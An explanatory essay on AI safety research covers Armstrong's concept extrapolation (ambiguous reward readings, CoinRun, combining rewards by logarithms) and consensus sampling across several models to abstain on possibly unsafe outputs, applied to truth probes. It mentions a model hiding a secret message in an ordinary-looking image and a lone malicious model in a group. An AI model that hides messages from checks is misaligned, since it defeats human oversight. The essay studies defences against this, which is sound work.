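Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, uses "concept extrapolation" to mean extending a concept or goal safely beyond the situations that defined it. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, he describes images in which smiling people always have the word "happy" written across them and unsmiling people have "sad". An AI system rewarded for "happy" images could be learning about faces or about text. When it is shown smiling people with "sad" written across them, it should generate both interpretations of its goal instead of choosing one.

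Unlabeled data show which interpretations of the labels are worth keeping. If every training image has the same digit at the top and bottom, hundreds of small curves could each explain the labels. New unlabeled images with different digits at the top and bottom narrow the possibilities to two useful interpretations, that the labels describe the top digit or that they describe the bottom one.

*CoinRun* (2023) tested this approach in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, so ordinary agents learned to go right and ignored coins elsewhere. The alternative method kept two possible reward functions and used a single bit of feedback to choose the correct one. A "prudent" version without that feedback maximized the average of the two.

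Averaging can still favor an outcome that is excellent under one reading and terrible under the other. Armstrong suggests adding the logarithms of the scores instead. Suppose the first outcome scores 100 on one reading and 0.01 on the other, while the second scores 10 on both. The first outcome has the higher average, about 50 compared with 10. But its base-10 logarithms add up to 0, compared with 2 for the second outcome, so adding logarithms favors the second.

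This works for goals because an agent can often satisfy two at once, for example by collecting the coin and then going right. But for a yes-or-no statement, there is no compromise between "true" and "false".

Daniel Filan, the interviewer, objected that two readings can be exact opposites. Someone might want a high bank balance, or might want a high balance only until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length and a low one after that. Once it reaches that length, no balance satisfies both readings. Armstrong answered that people should ignore such reversals unless there is evidence for them, and added that conservative combination was a placeholder, not a full method.

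His answer is a good reason to discard a candidate that reverses the truth for no apparent reason. It doesn't rule out the human-belief feature, because there are obvious reasons for a model trained on human text to represent what people believe.

### Agreement among whole models

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested abstention when truth probes disagree. The closest work compares whole models. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, address dangers that inspection of an output can't reveal, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking image. Their method uses k models, of which at least s are assumed to be safe:

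1. Pick a model at random and have it generate an output.
2. Find the probability that each of the k models gives to this output.
3. Accept the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all k.
4. If it is rejected, try again, and abstain after R failed rounds.

Suppose the method requires two of three models to be safe. If the models assign probabilities of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.30 to an output, the method accepts that output 18 percent of the time. It always accepts an output if all three models assign it the same probability.

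If the method runs for at most R rounds, the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average for the s safest models. If that average is one in a million and R is 10, the limit is one in 100,000. How often the method abstains depends on how much the models overlap. If each round has a 30 percent chance of returning an output, the method abstains 2.8 percent of the time after ten rounds, but if the chance is 1 percent, it abstains 90 percent of the time. Kalai and colleagues tried the method on artificial distributions and image generation, and warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little.

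They also stress that the method fails if all the models produce unsafe outputs for the same prompt. Truth probes fail in the same way when the list of candidates lacks the truth feature and all the candidates share an error. They then agree on a wrong answer, and the question isn't flagged. If eight candidates made independent errors on 10 percent of questions, they would all be wrong on only one question in 100 million, but if they all followed the same misconception, they would all be wrong every time it came up. Probes on a single model seem especially likely to share errors, because they read the same activations and often come from the same contrast pairs.

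Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, extend the theory to lists without a perfect classifier. Their strategy can match the best candidate on the questions it answers, but it then repeats any mistakes that candidate makes on them.

Kalai and colleagues accept that their method may discard the best output, since a lone "genius" model could also be the malicious one. The same trade-off applies to truth probes, because on questions where people are mistaken, the truth feature may be the only one that gives the right answer. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) builds on consensus sampling by identifying models that are unsafe for a particular task and excluding them from the group's decision. It assumes that safe models outnumber unsafe ones. There is no guarantee that most candidate truth probes track the truth, and a rule that excluded probes for frequently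 disagreeing with the rest might remove the truth feature first.
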